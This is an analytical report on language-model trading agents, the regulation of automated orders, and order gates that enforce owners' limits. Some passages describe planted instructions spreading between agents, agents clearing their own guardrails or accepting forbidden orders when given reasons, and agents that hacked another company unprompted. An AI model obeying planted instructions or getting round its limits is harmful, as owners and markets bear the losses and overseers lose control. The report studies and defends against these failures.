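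A hijacked agent can also spread harmful instructions through messages. If each message reaches *k* agents, and each has probability *p* of following the instruction and passing it on, one hijacked agent hijacks *k* × *p* others on average. The spread can keep growing only if that number is above 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* takes *p* from tests of planted instructions, where the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed them in 10.7% of cases. At that rate, the number exceeds 1 when each message reaches ten agents. The number of agents needed is probably higher in practice, because an agent that follows an instruction won't always pass it on.

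### Evidence that agents steady a market

Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market in which language-model agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had a good estimate of the stock's value, the price tracked that value more closely as their share of the market grew.

The benefit disappeared when all the agents read the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In a market of only agents, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions in what they read.

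In several other experiments, agents herded less than the warnings might suggest. Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that agents did not reliably produce the large bubbles that human traders do.

The ECB describes a game in which AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. In a Q&A about this kind of experiment, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) says language-model agents often made different choices in the same situation because they had different expectations of what the others would do. Simpler agents that learned by trial and error acted alike more often.

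Other simulations suggest the opposite. Ren and colleagues describe TwinMarket, a simulation in which optimistic beliefs spread among up to 1,000 agents and produced bubbles. In another experiment, a trading program learned to manipulate an agent through posts on a simulated social network and raised its own profit by about 50%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Federal Reserve experiments tested whether agents copy other traders against their own information. The 400 agents in the headline crash each reacted to the same false story without copying anyone, and an agent that ignores other traders can still do that.

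### The Bank of England's warning

In the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that if agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they "could amplify volatility in stress". She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly". The speech is more cautious than the account in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which says the Bank warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Breeden used the word "meltdown" when asking whether markets need safeguards that could stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused one.

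The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee took a similar view in March. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as financial firms expand their use of advanced AI. The Bank is now working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on a simulated market of language-model portfolio managers. One aim, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), is to help central banks observe how such agents behave.

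Ren and colleagues found no study that applies the standard measures of herding to agents trading in real markets, and none that documents coordination between agents at different firms. Brokers could help supply the missing evidence. Robinhood, for example, knows which accounts its customers have opened for agents and what each account trades.

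## What do the rules on automated trading require, and whom do they bind?

Brokers can see what their customers' agents trade. In the United States, they must also check orders before sending them to an exchange. The European Union puts similar duties mainly on the firm that runs the trading algorithm. Neither set of rules mentions language models, but the US rule covers orders from any source, and the EU rules cover orders from any algorithm.

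### The US market access rule

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders), and brokers that give customers this access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). Each order carries a broker's identifier, and according to FINRA, that broker is legally responsible for the order, whether the customer is an individual, a bank or a hedge fund.

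The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer past a credit or capital threshold the broker set beforehand. The threshold applies to the customer's total, so if a broker allows a customer $50,000 and $48,000 is already in use, it must reject an order for $3,000, even if the order looks reasonable.

The broker must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, judged individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. An agent that repeats a ten-share purchase 40 times a minute should trigger one of these checks. But the rule sets no numerical limits, so each broker chooses its own, and the system as a whole only has to be "reasonably designed".

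Other checks concern legal compliance. The broker must block trades in securities that a customer may not trade, and admit only people and accounts it has approved. Its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep all these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund can't raise its own threshold and an agent's built-in risk module can't replace the broker's checks. As an exception, the broker may assign some of the legal checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker can't assign the financial thresholds, and it remains responsible even for the checks it assigns.

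At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. A limit like Knight Capital's, which wasn't connected to the software sending the orders, doesn't satisfy the rule.

The rule doesn't require anyone to test a trading strategy before using it. Since 2016, FINRA has partly filled this gap by requiring its members' staff to register if they design or significantly modify trading algorithms. Writing an agent's prompt could plausibly count as designing an algorithm, but this is unclear. FINRA's rule doesn't cover the engineers who trained the model, because they work for an AI company.

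### When an agent counts as algorithmic trading in the EU

MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing in February on how national regulators should apply the law.

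ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) interprets the definition of algorithmic trading broadly. The relevant order parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Software that only chooses which venue receives the order doesn't count.

A system that trades algorithmically still meets the definition of algorithmic trading when a person approves its orders. Suppose an agent at an investment firm drafts an order for 10 shares of ROAR with a limit of $49, and a trader approves it. The firm is trading algorithmically because the agent chose the stock, the quantity and the price. The firm would not be trading algorithmically if the agent only reported that ROAR looked cheap and the trader decided the rest.

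An agent could also write "buy 10 shares at $49" in a chat and leave the trader to type in the order. ESMA's exemption for software that informs a trader is based on the assumption that the software determines none of the order's parameters, so this case falls between exempt software and automated trading. A firm probably shouldn't rely on manual order entry to keep it outside the rules.

### What RTS 6 requires

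The detailed duties of investment firms are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which is much more precise than the US rule.

A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using it. The algorithm must not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets, and it must keep working under stress. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch and every substantial update. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments and venues, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders.

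The testing duty is hard to apply to a language model because the same model may choose a different trade when a situation comes up again, so passing a test once proves little. A firm would have to repeat each scenario many times and decide how much variation it can accept. RTS 6 doesn't specify how much is acceptable. It exempts an algorithm from most of these testing duties if the algorithm doesn't lead to order execution, for example because people carry out its suggestions by hand.

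Once the algorithm is running, every order must pass four pre-trade controls: a permitted price range, a maximum value, a maximum volume and a cap on the number of messages sent to the market. The firm also needs a throttle that switches the system off after a strategy has repeated a preset number of times. The system then stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This throttle would quickly stop an agent stuck in a loop.

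The firm may send an order that these controls have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. In that time, an agent sending 40 orders a minute would send about three more, while Knight's router, at its average pace, would have made about 7,400 trades. An alert also does not stop orders by itself, so the throttle is more useful protection against a fast error.

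RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately at every venue. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. Cancelling orders doesn't close positions the firm already holds. Separate provisions require arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

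The firm needs enough staff who understand the systems and strategies, and its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can use the kill functionality. Each year the risk function writes a validation report for senior management to approve. The firm also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators checked how well firms applied the pre-trade controls, following up on the 2022 Nordic flash crash, which began with a mistyped Citigroup order. Most firms had the controls, but practices differed widely and weren't always robust.

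ESMA's briefing now specifies that traders and trading desks must not be able to override a hard block, or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The briefing discusses human traders, but the same standard ought to apply to an agent. Several of the systems that Wang and Saxena scored would fail it, because the agent can clear its own guardrails.

### Using somebody else's model

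Most firms that run a trading agent will rent the model from an AI company. Under RTS 6, a firm that buys or outsources its trading software stays fully responsible for meeting the rules and must have the knowledge and documentation to do so. ESMA adds that the firm must be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the provider's consent.

A firm should be able to stop the model's orders easily, since its own code can sit between the model and the market, but keeping track of changes to the model is harder. The firm must record when each material change to its trading software happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. ESMA suggests retesting after a firm changes provider or retrains a machine-learning component, and warns that small changes can add up to a material one. If the AI company updates the model without notice, the firm can't keep the required record, so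 it would need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees advance notice.

ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The law firm CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable in this way.

The EU's AI Act adds little. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the Act treats credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI, but not trading. The list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. For now, a trading agent that deals directly with people may only have to meet transparency requirements.

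### Three owners, three sets of duties

The rules work best when a professional firm runs the agent.

| Who runs the agent | Who must check its orders in the US | Who must check its orders in the EU | Who must enforce the owner's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund | The broker whose identifier is on the order | The fund's manager, its access provider or both | The fund's manager |
| A retail customer using a chatbot | The broker whose identifier is on the order | The broker, but how far is unclear | Nobody except the customer |
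| The owner of a crypto wallet on a decentralised venue | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly | Nobody except the owner |

A US hedge fund is usually a customer under the market access rule, so the rule requires its broker to have controls but doesn't require the fund to have its own. The fund's manager still owes duties to investors and would be reckless to rely on the broker's controls alone.

In the EU, whether RTS 6 binds a fund directly depends on how the fund reaches the market. RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade algorithmically. It also applies to a fund that is a direct member of a trading venue, even if the fund doesn't otherwise need authorisation as an investment firm.

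Other funds trade through direct electronic access, which means sending orders under a member's trading code. The member must then run its own controls on every order, separate from the fund's, and only the member may change the settings. If the fund isn't an investment firm under MiFID II, the member alone is responsible for compliance.

CMS notes that many investment firms have neither a direct connection nor this kind of access, and instead pass orders to another firm to execute. ESMA's briefing makes the executing firm responsible when somebody else's algorithm generated the order. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading.

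When a retail customer's chatbot buys shares on a US exchange, the market access rule requires the broker whose identifier is on the order to check the order first. This may not be the customer's own broker, since retail brokers often pass orders to a trading firm. If that firm fills the order itself, the order never reaches an exchange or alternative trading system, and the rule arguably doesn't apply. The customer's broker still has a general duty under FINRA's Rule 3110 to supervise its business.

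The market access rule also covers only securities. So if an agent buys ROAR and bitcoin through the same app, the rule may require the broker to check the ROAR order but let the broker decide whether to check the bitcoin order.

EU retail customers aren't investment firms, so RTS 6 doesn't bind them. An ordinary brokerage app probably doesn't count as direct electronic access, because the broker decides how and when to forward the order. If ESMA's view of executing firms extends to retail customers, their brokers would be responsible for RTS 6 compliance, including testing. That seems unworkable when each customer can connect a different model with a different prompt. ESMA expects firms outside the algorithmic rules to have basic controls against erroneous orders, such as maximum order values and checks that the account has enough cash.

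The AI company has no duty under either set of rules merely because a customer uses its model to trade.

On a decentralised crypto venue, a program on a blockchain executes trades directly from the owner's wallet. The US rule binds brokers and dealers that give access to securities trading. These trades may not involve a security, and even if a token legally counts as one, there may be no broker or dealer for the rule to bind. RTS 6 similarly applies to investment firms, and a person trading their own money generally isn't one.

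These two sets of rules give nobody a clear duty to stop a bad order, though other laws may apply, for example to a company that runs agents for thousands of users. Any limits are voluntary, like the ones DX Research Group added for its event.

A decentralised venue's code may liquidate leveraged positions, but this mainly protects the traders on the other side, because the owner has lost the collateral by then.

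### A permitted order can still break the mandate

Even where the rules clearly bind a broker, they don't require it to enforce the customer's instructions to the agent. Under the market access rule, the financial checks must limit "the financial exposure of the broker or dealer". FINRA says the controls protect, among other things, the broker's own finances, other market participants, fair trading and the stability of the financial system. Customers benefit from these controls, but none of the checks compares an order with the customer's instructions.

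Suppose an owner puts $10,000 in a cash account and tells an agent to hold shares in large US companies, never borrow, and keep each holding below 25% of the account.

| The agent's order | The broker's checks | The owner's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $2,000 of a large company | Pass | Allows it |
| Buy $10,000 of one small company | Pass | Forbids it |
| Buy $12,000 of shares | Reject | Forbids it |
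| Buy $500 of a large company twice within seconds, on purpose | May reject the second as a duplicate | Allows it |

The $10,000 order is tiny for the market, has a normal price and uses money already in the account. If the small company fails, the account owner bears the entire loss. A fully funded account carries very little risk for the broker, so the broker's financial checks are least likely to block an order when all the risk is the customer's.

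The legal checks don't help either, because they cover securities laws and the rules of exchanges and bodies such as FINRA, not an instruction typed into a chat. The rule does mention thresholds for a particular sector or security "where appropriate". A broker could use one to enforce the owner's 25% limit, but the rule doesn't require it to.

RTS 6 requires professional firms to set position limits and to block orders from traders who lack permission for a particular instrument. Since the firm writes both the mandate and the limits, it can make them match.

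Under Regulation Best Interest, US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. If an outside agent picks the stock, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation. That argument looks weaker when the broker supplies the agent, as Robinhood now does inside its own app.

### What US regulators and lawmakers have done

FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to the 2026 edition of its annual oversight report, published in December 2025. FINRA's *GenAI*, the online version of that section, says the existing rules are "technologically neutral" and continue to apply. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human involvement, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. It also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors.

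The advice is for brokers using AI in their own business, most commonly to summarise documents and extract information. It doesn't cover customers who connect an outside agent to a brokerage account.

In the January post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA chief regulatory operations officer Ruppert listed "trade execution agents" among six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore, and said the post created no new requirements.

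FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

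A firm that followed the last suggestion literally couldn't run a trading agent. The suggestion isn't a ban, and FINRA presumably has AI office assistants in mind. Still, brokers are selling customers the same access that FINRA suggests withholding from agents inside the firm.

On 23 June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about retail trading by agents, after brokers had begun to open accounts to them, a move that Finder connects to Robinhood's launch. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) summarises the letter, in which the lawmakers noted that brokers' disclosures may disclaim control, supervision and auditing of the agents, and asked whether existing securities laws are enough.

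More specifically, they asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's obligations, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size.

The lawmakers wanted written answers by 31 July, but the SEC doesn't appear to have published a reply. In October, the director of the SEC's investment management division told investment advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That suggests advisers should follow their existing duties for now, but it doesn't answer the lawmakers' questions about brokers.

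### The model-risk guidance that leaves agents out

Since 2011, large US banks have followed official guidance on model risk, which covers how to test, validate and monitor the models they rely on. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance.

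The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a conventional neural network that a bank uses to forecast prices. It doesn't cover a language-model agent that reads the forecast and decides what to buy, although the agent has more freedom to do damage.

The same footnote says a bank's general risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. *American Banker* has published opposing opinion articles on the exclusion. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that the existing expectations still apply.

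The exclusion probably matters less than it seems to. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it never covered retail customers who trade through a chatbot. It also isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The standard method would also be hard to apply, because the guidance recommends understanding a vendor model's design and development data, which an AI company is unlikely to share in full.

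The OCC, one of the other two regulators, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) a public request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, a note from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

The case for keeping the rules technology-neutral is strongest where an order enters the market. An order for $444 billion of shares is dangerous whether a person, a script or a language model produced it, and the same size limit stops it in each case. A rule written around today's agents could also be out of date within a year. Under both the US and EU rules, a regulated firm can't escape responsibility by blaming its software supplier.

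Neutral rules work less well for what happens before an agent places an order. Ren and colleagues point out that the official record of orders still shows what an agent ordered, but no longer why. To explain an order, an investigator would also need the agent's inputs, memory, model version and authorisation. A requirement to keep these records would be a fairly modest agent-specific rule.

Offences that depend on a state of mind are harder to apply to trading agents. US securities fraud generally requires scienter, meaning intent or something close to it. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace scienter if an agent commits the offence and no person is behind it. Hall starts from a real incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. The market access rule avoids this difficulty because a broker can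 violate it by having poor controls, whatever anyone intended. But the rule makes the broker responsible for its controls and leaves open who is responsible for the fraud.

Checks on individual orders also can't deal with many agents selling at once, as in the simulated crash. The House letter mentions this risk too, but neither the market access rule nor RTS 6 requires anyone to count the accounts that run on the same model.

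Addressing the gap between a broker's limits and a customer's mandate doesn't require a rule about AI. Customers who connected simple trading scripts to their accounts years ago faced the same gap. Agents make it more pressing because they bring many more people into automated trading, and because the mandate is now often a few sentences that no software checks. Regulators could require any broker that accepts automated orders from retail customers to let each customer set limits on order size, holdings and losses, and to prevent the customer's software from changing them. The broker would then have a duty to enforce the part of the mandate that the customer can express in numbers.

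## How can a limit be enforced outside the model?

An owner can put part of a mandate into numbers, such as a maximum order size. These numbers are part of a human-set frame, which is the set of objectives and limits that people fix in advance and that only people may widen. The numbers restrict an agent only if a program, called an order gate, checks each order against them before it reaches the market. The broker can run the gate, or the owner can run it between the agent and the broker. Only ten of the 26 agent systems that Wang and Saxena scored had any such limit.

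### From proposal to order

The model first proposes a structured order, with fixed fields for the stock, side, quantity, order type and limit price, which code can compare with the limits. The model may attach an explanation, but this has no effect on the decision, so giving reasons can't get a forbidden order approved. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable was more likely to accept a forbidden order after reading the trader's reasons for it.

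Code then checks the order against the mandate and the account's current holdings, open orders and cash. It should get the account data from the broker, because the agent's own record may be wrong, as Lobstar Wilde's was. Ren and colleagues recommend that every stage involving an agent have at least one source of evidence that the agent doesn't control.

If the order passes the gate, a separate component sends it. Only this component holds the broker credentials (the keys or passwords that allow trading). If the agent has them too, it can skip the gate. This is easy to get wrong on a home computer, where an agent with access to the owner's files may be able to read the credentials.

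In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) add a safeguard between checking an order and sending it. When an order passes the check, the gate issues a single-use, expiring token tied to that exact order. The sending component verifies the token first, so if the order changes from 10 shares to 100 after the check, the token no longer matches and the component does not send the order. Unlike tastytrade's server, the gate issues a token only if the order also complies with the mandate.

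The gate should fail closed, meaning it rejects orders when it can't verify something important, such as the account's holdings. The drawback is that the agent can't sell during an outage. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend arranging a manual route in advance, with its own approvals and records.

### A frame for a $100,000 account

As an example, take an owner who gives an agent a $100,000 account and four limits:

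- The agent may trade only stocks on a permitted list.
- No order may exceed $5,000.
- No position may exceed $10,000.
- If the account loses $1,500 in a day, the agent must stop trading.

The agent decides that ROAR, which is on the list, is a bargain at $50 and sends six orders for 100 shares each. The table assumes that each accepted order fills immediately and that the price stays at $50.

| Order | Value | Position if it fills | Order check | Position check |
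|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5,000 | $5,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | $5,000 | $10,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | $5,000 | $15,000 | Pass | Reject |
| Fourth to sixth | $5,000 each | $15,000 | Pass | Reject |

With only the order check, the agent would end up with $30,000 of ROAR, although the same check would have rejected a single order for $30,000. Without trying to evade the limit, the agent might split the purchase to get a better price, or repeat an order because it no longer has a record of the last one.

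The permitted list also blocks some trades that the dollar limits would allow. Selling one put contract with a $100 strike and no protective leg brings in only about $100, so a simple check on order value would pass it even though it can lose $9,900. The gate rejects it because options aren't on the list. For sales of permitted stocks, the gate also has to confirm that the account owns the shares, or the agent could open a short position.

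The frame has no check that compares an order's price with the current market price. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so both would pass the $5,000 limit, but a price check would catch the mistake.

### What the daily halt does

The $1,500 halt should be measured from the account's value at the start of the day and include losses on positions the agent still holds. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the halt by not selling its losing positions. When the account reaches the limit, the gate rejects new orders and cancels open ones. It leaves existing positions alone, since forced selling by many agents at once can deepen a crash.

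The halt works well against an agent that keeps making bad trades. An agent stuck in a loop that loses $600 a minute would reach the limit in two and a half minutes.

The $1,500 limit gives much less protection against a fall in stocks the agent already owns. If the account holds ten positions of $10,000 and all of them open 8% lower after bad overnight news, it loses $8,000 before the agent can trade. The account can therefore lose more than $1,500 in a day.

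Losses can also build up over several days. An agent that loses $1,500 on each of 21 trading days loses $31,500 in a month. The halt should therefore stay in force until a person lifts it, as with the throttle in RTS 6.

### Counting orders that haven't filled

The position check has to include orders that are still waiting to fill. Suppose an agent places six limit orders, each for 100 shares of ROAR at $49, while the price is $50. Until they fill, the broker's records show no ROAR in the account, so a gate that checks only holdings passes all six. If the price then drops to $49, the account can end up with 600 shares worth $29,400.

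If the gate counts open orders, the first two use up $9,800 of the $10,000 limit and the third is rejected.

The SEC rejected a commenter's suggestion that its market access rule count only completed trades toward a limit, because a customer can build up a large exposure very quickly by sending orders. The European Commission's RTS 6 likewise requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

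The SEC lets brokers discount open orders if a reasonable risk model shows that many of them won't fill. This makes sense for a professional firm that constantly places and cancels orders, but it would be risky for the six ROAR orders because they all have the same price and would probably fill together. A model that gave each order a 20% chance of filling would put the exposure at $5,880, even though the actual exposure would likely be either close to zero or $29,400.

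An open sell order, unlike an open purchase, shouldn't count until it fills. If the account holds $10,000 of ROAR and has an order to sell half of it at $60, the gate shouldn't make room for another $5,000 purchase until the sale has gone through. A cancelled purchase should keep counting until the broker confirms the cancellation, and one that timed out should count until the broker's records show what happened to it.

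The gate also has to process orders one at a time, or reserve part of the limit for each order before checking the next. Otherwise, it could approve two orders that arrive together against the same unused $5,000.

### Testing the separation of decision and authority

Gong and colleagues tested their separated design with 48 scripted cases from four areas of finance, including investment operations. Of these, 36 were attempts to take an unauthorised action, eight were legitimate actions, and four tested what happened when a paid service didn't arrive. They compared the design with an agent that could act directly and with a baseline they call "prompt policy".

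| | Unauthorised actions accepted | Legitimate actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Prompt policy | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separated design | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The "prompt policy" baseline is misleadingly named, because it consists of coded checks in the software around the agent, and no language model took part in the tests. The 20 accepted actions show how such checks can fail when nothing ties the check to the action that follows. They don't measure how often a model breaks rules in its prompt.

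The prompt-policy checks caught all 16 attempts that involved an excessive amount, a forbidden asset, an expired mandate or a missing approval. They missed all 20 that used an outdated policy, a planted instruction, a repeated authorisation, or a change of recipient or payment route after the check. The separated design blocked these because the sending component rechecked the token, the current policy and the exact action just before sending.

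The perfect score is little evidence of how secure a real system would be. Gong and colleagues designed both the mechanism and the attacks on it, and they point out that rates of exactly zero or 100% are expected when a safeguard is mandatory or absent. They didn't test stolen keys, a compromised gate or several orders arriving at once. The tests do show that the mechanism works as intended, and that a check is much weaker if the order can change afterwards.

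### What a gate costs

A gate can also interfere with legitimate trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,680 simulated sessions with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes, and the model could place orders once a minute.

In some sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots (units of the simulated asset) cheaply, and neither model triggered a conduct alert. In the other sessions, it acted as a market maker, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one to earn the difference. Both models sometimes traded with themselves in these sessions because a new buy order matched their own earlier sell order, or vice versa. Such self-matches create trading volume without changing ownership, and regulators can treat them as manipulation if they are deliberate.

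The researchers tested Sonnet with and without a gate, and with and without a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, so they measure how much of the market-making job the model completed.

| Sonnet 5.5 as market maker | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, no reminder | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| No gate, reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
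| Gate, no reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Gate, reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

The gate eliminated self-matches but reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15% on average. Most of this reduction seems to have come from a different rule, since 63 of the gate's 89 rejections were for quoting at too many price levels and only 16 were for self-matches. A gate that blocked only self-matches would presumably have reduced fills much less.

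The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no detectable effect on its fills. Haiku traded with itself in only 3 of 240 sessions without a gate, and the reminder reduced its fills by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit. An owner would have to test a reminder on the model they use.

The size of a limit matters as well. Nandi and colleagues also tested ordinary trading programs under a cap on the total size of their open orders. A cap of twice the quantity normally on offer at the best price had almost no effect on a program that buys on a schedule. When they halved the cap, the program completed 20 percentage points less of its order.

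Because the gate rejects every self-match, an alarm for self-matches can never go off, however badly the agent behaves. To learn how the agent behaves, the owner has to look at the orders the gate rejected. Nandi and colleagues found that a trader can deliberately evade rule-based surveillance, which is another reason not to treat an absence of alerts as proof of good conduct.

These results come from a simulated market and two models from one company, with extended reasoning switched off. The 15% is therefore not a general estimate of what a gate costs, especially for an owner who only rebalances a few holdings.

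### Turning a verbal mandate into limits

Many owners will write "invest cautiously" and never choose a dollar limit. In *OpenPM*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) convert such a mandate into typed limits, meaning named fields with numerical values that code can check. Three preset words have fixed meanings:

| Mandate | Most in one stock | Most stocks held | Minimum cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
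| Balanced | 10% | 20 | None given |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | None given |

In a $100,000 account, "balanced" would produce the same $10,000 position limit as in the ROAR example.

If the owner writes something else, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model fills in the same fields once, before trading starts, and gives a confidence level. Code then adjusts every proposed portfolio to fit the limits, and the trading model can't change what "cautious" means after a week of losses.

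The translation can still be wrong. When the wording is contradictory or the model isn't confident, OpenPM flags the mandate and uses the "balanced" limits. That default is questionable for a real account, because a retiree who gave unclear instructions could end up with no required cash and twice as much in one stock as under "conservative". Asking the owner to confirm the limits would be safer.

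Cai and colleagues tested five models under the balanced mandate. In all 90 portfolios, the models kept to both explicit limits without any correction, and in 24 of them the largest holding was exactly 10%. The code still had to reduce holdings in 37 portfolios to meet a separate limit on stocks that are hard to trade, which the models couldn't see directly. Two of the weaker models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini, accounted for 33 of the 37. Enforcing limits in code can therefore be useful even when a model follows its instructions, because some limits depend on information the model doesn't have.

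Models do worse when they have to satisfy several limits at once. In *BiasMix-Finance*, Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 to divide money among 16 funds under limits on volatility, fees and concentration. The prompts also contained a nudge, such as hype about small companies. The first drafts broke at least one limit in 67.2% of test cases, including every case for the conservative profile, whose limits were deliberately very tight. All three models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

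Kukreja and colleagues used code to replace each draft portfolio that broke a limit with the closest permitted one, rather than rejecting it. This reduced the violation rate to zero. The median correction was equivalent to moving about 4.7% of the money from one fund to another, so most portfolios stayed close to what the model had proposed.

Repair works well for a whole portfolio but can be dangerous for a single order. If a gate trims an options spread by removing the protective leg, it creates the uncovered position it should have prevented. It is safer to reject such an order and tell the agent why.

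### Training a model to respect a mandate

A developer could also train a model to follow the limits instead of using a gate. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* with a portfolio program trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. The program, which was not a language model, divided money among ten funds each day under six rules that changed with the state of the market. For example, it had to hold 40–80% in shares in a rising market but at most 30% in a crisis.

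The researchers trained the programs on data up to 2020 and tested them on the period from January 2021 to May 2026. For comparison, they included a simple untrained allocator that starts with an equal amount in each fund and adjusts the mix only when the rules require it.

| | Days in breach | Total return | Return per unit of risk (Sharpe ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for returns only (two versions) | 96–98% | 92–116% | 0.69–0.76 |
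| Trained with a penalty for breaches | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| Trained to respect the mandate | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Simple allocator | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

The penalty worked poorly because the program could still gain by breaking a rule when the extra return exceeded the penalty. The new training method adds a separate term for the probability that a portfolio follows the rules. This reduced breaches to 4.8% of days, which is still about 12 trading days a year. On crisis days, when the owner presumably cares most about the limits, the rate was about 25%.

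The simple allocator never broke the rules and earned more than the program trained to follow them, so perfect compliance need not reduce returns more than learned compliance does. The comparison covers one mandate and one period and leaves out trading costs, so it doesn't show that simple allocation always earns more.

Training can still be useful alongside a gate. If the program usually proposes permitted portfolios, the gate has less to correct, and the final trades stay closer to what the program proposed. But Yıldız and colleagues call enforcement at the time of trading "non-negotiable" for real use.

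### What a gate lets through

A gate can't block a bad trade that stays within its limits. In the $100,000 account, the agent could put $10,000 into each of ten airlines on the permitted list. If airline shares fell by 30%, the account would lose $30,000 even though no order broke a limit. A limit per industry would help here, but no set of limits can rule out every bad portfolio and still leave the agent something to decide.

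The limits themselves may be wrong. If the owner types $50,000 instead of $5,000, the gate will enforce $50,000. Professional firms make such mistakes too. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some hadn't set reasonable order limits or credit thresholds in advance. A limit can also go out of date, for example if the owner withdraws half the money and the position limit stays at $10,000.

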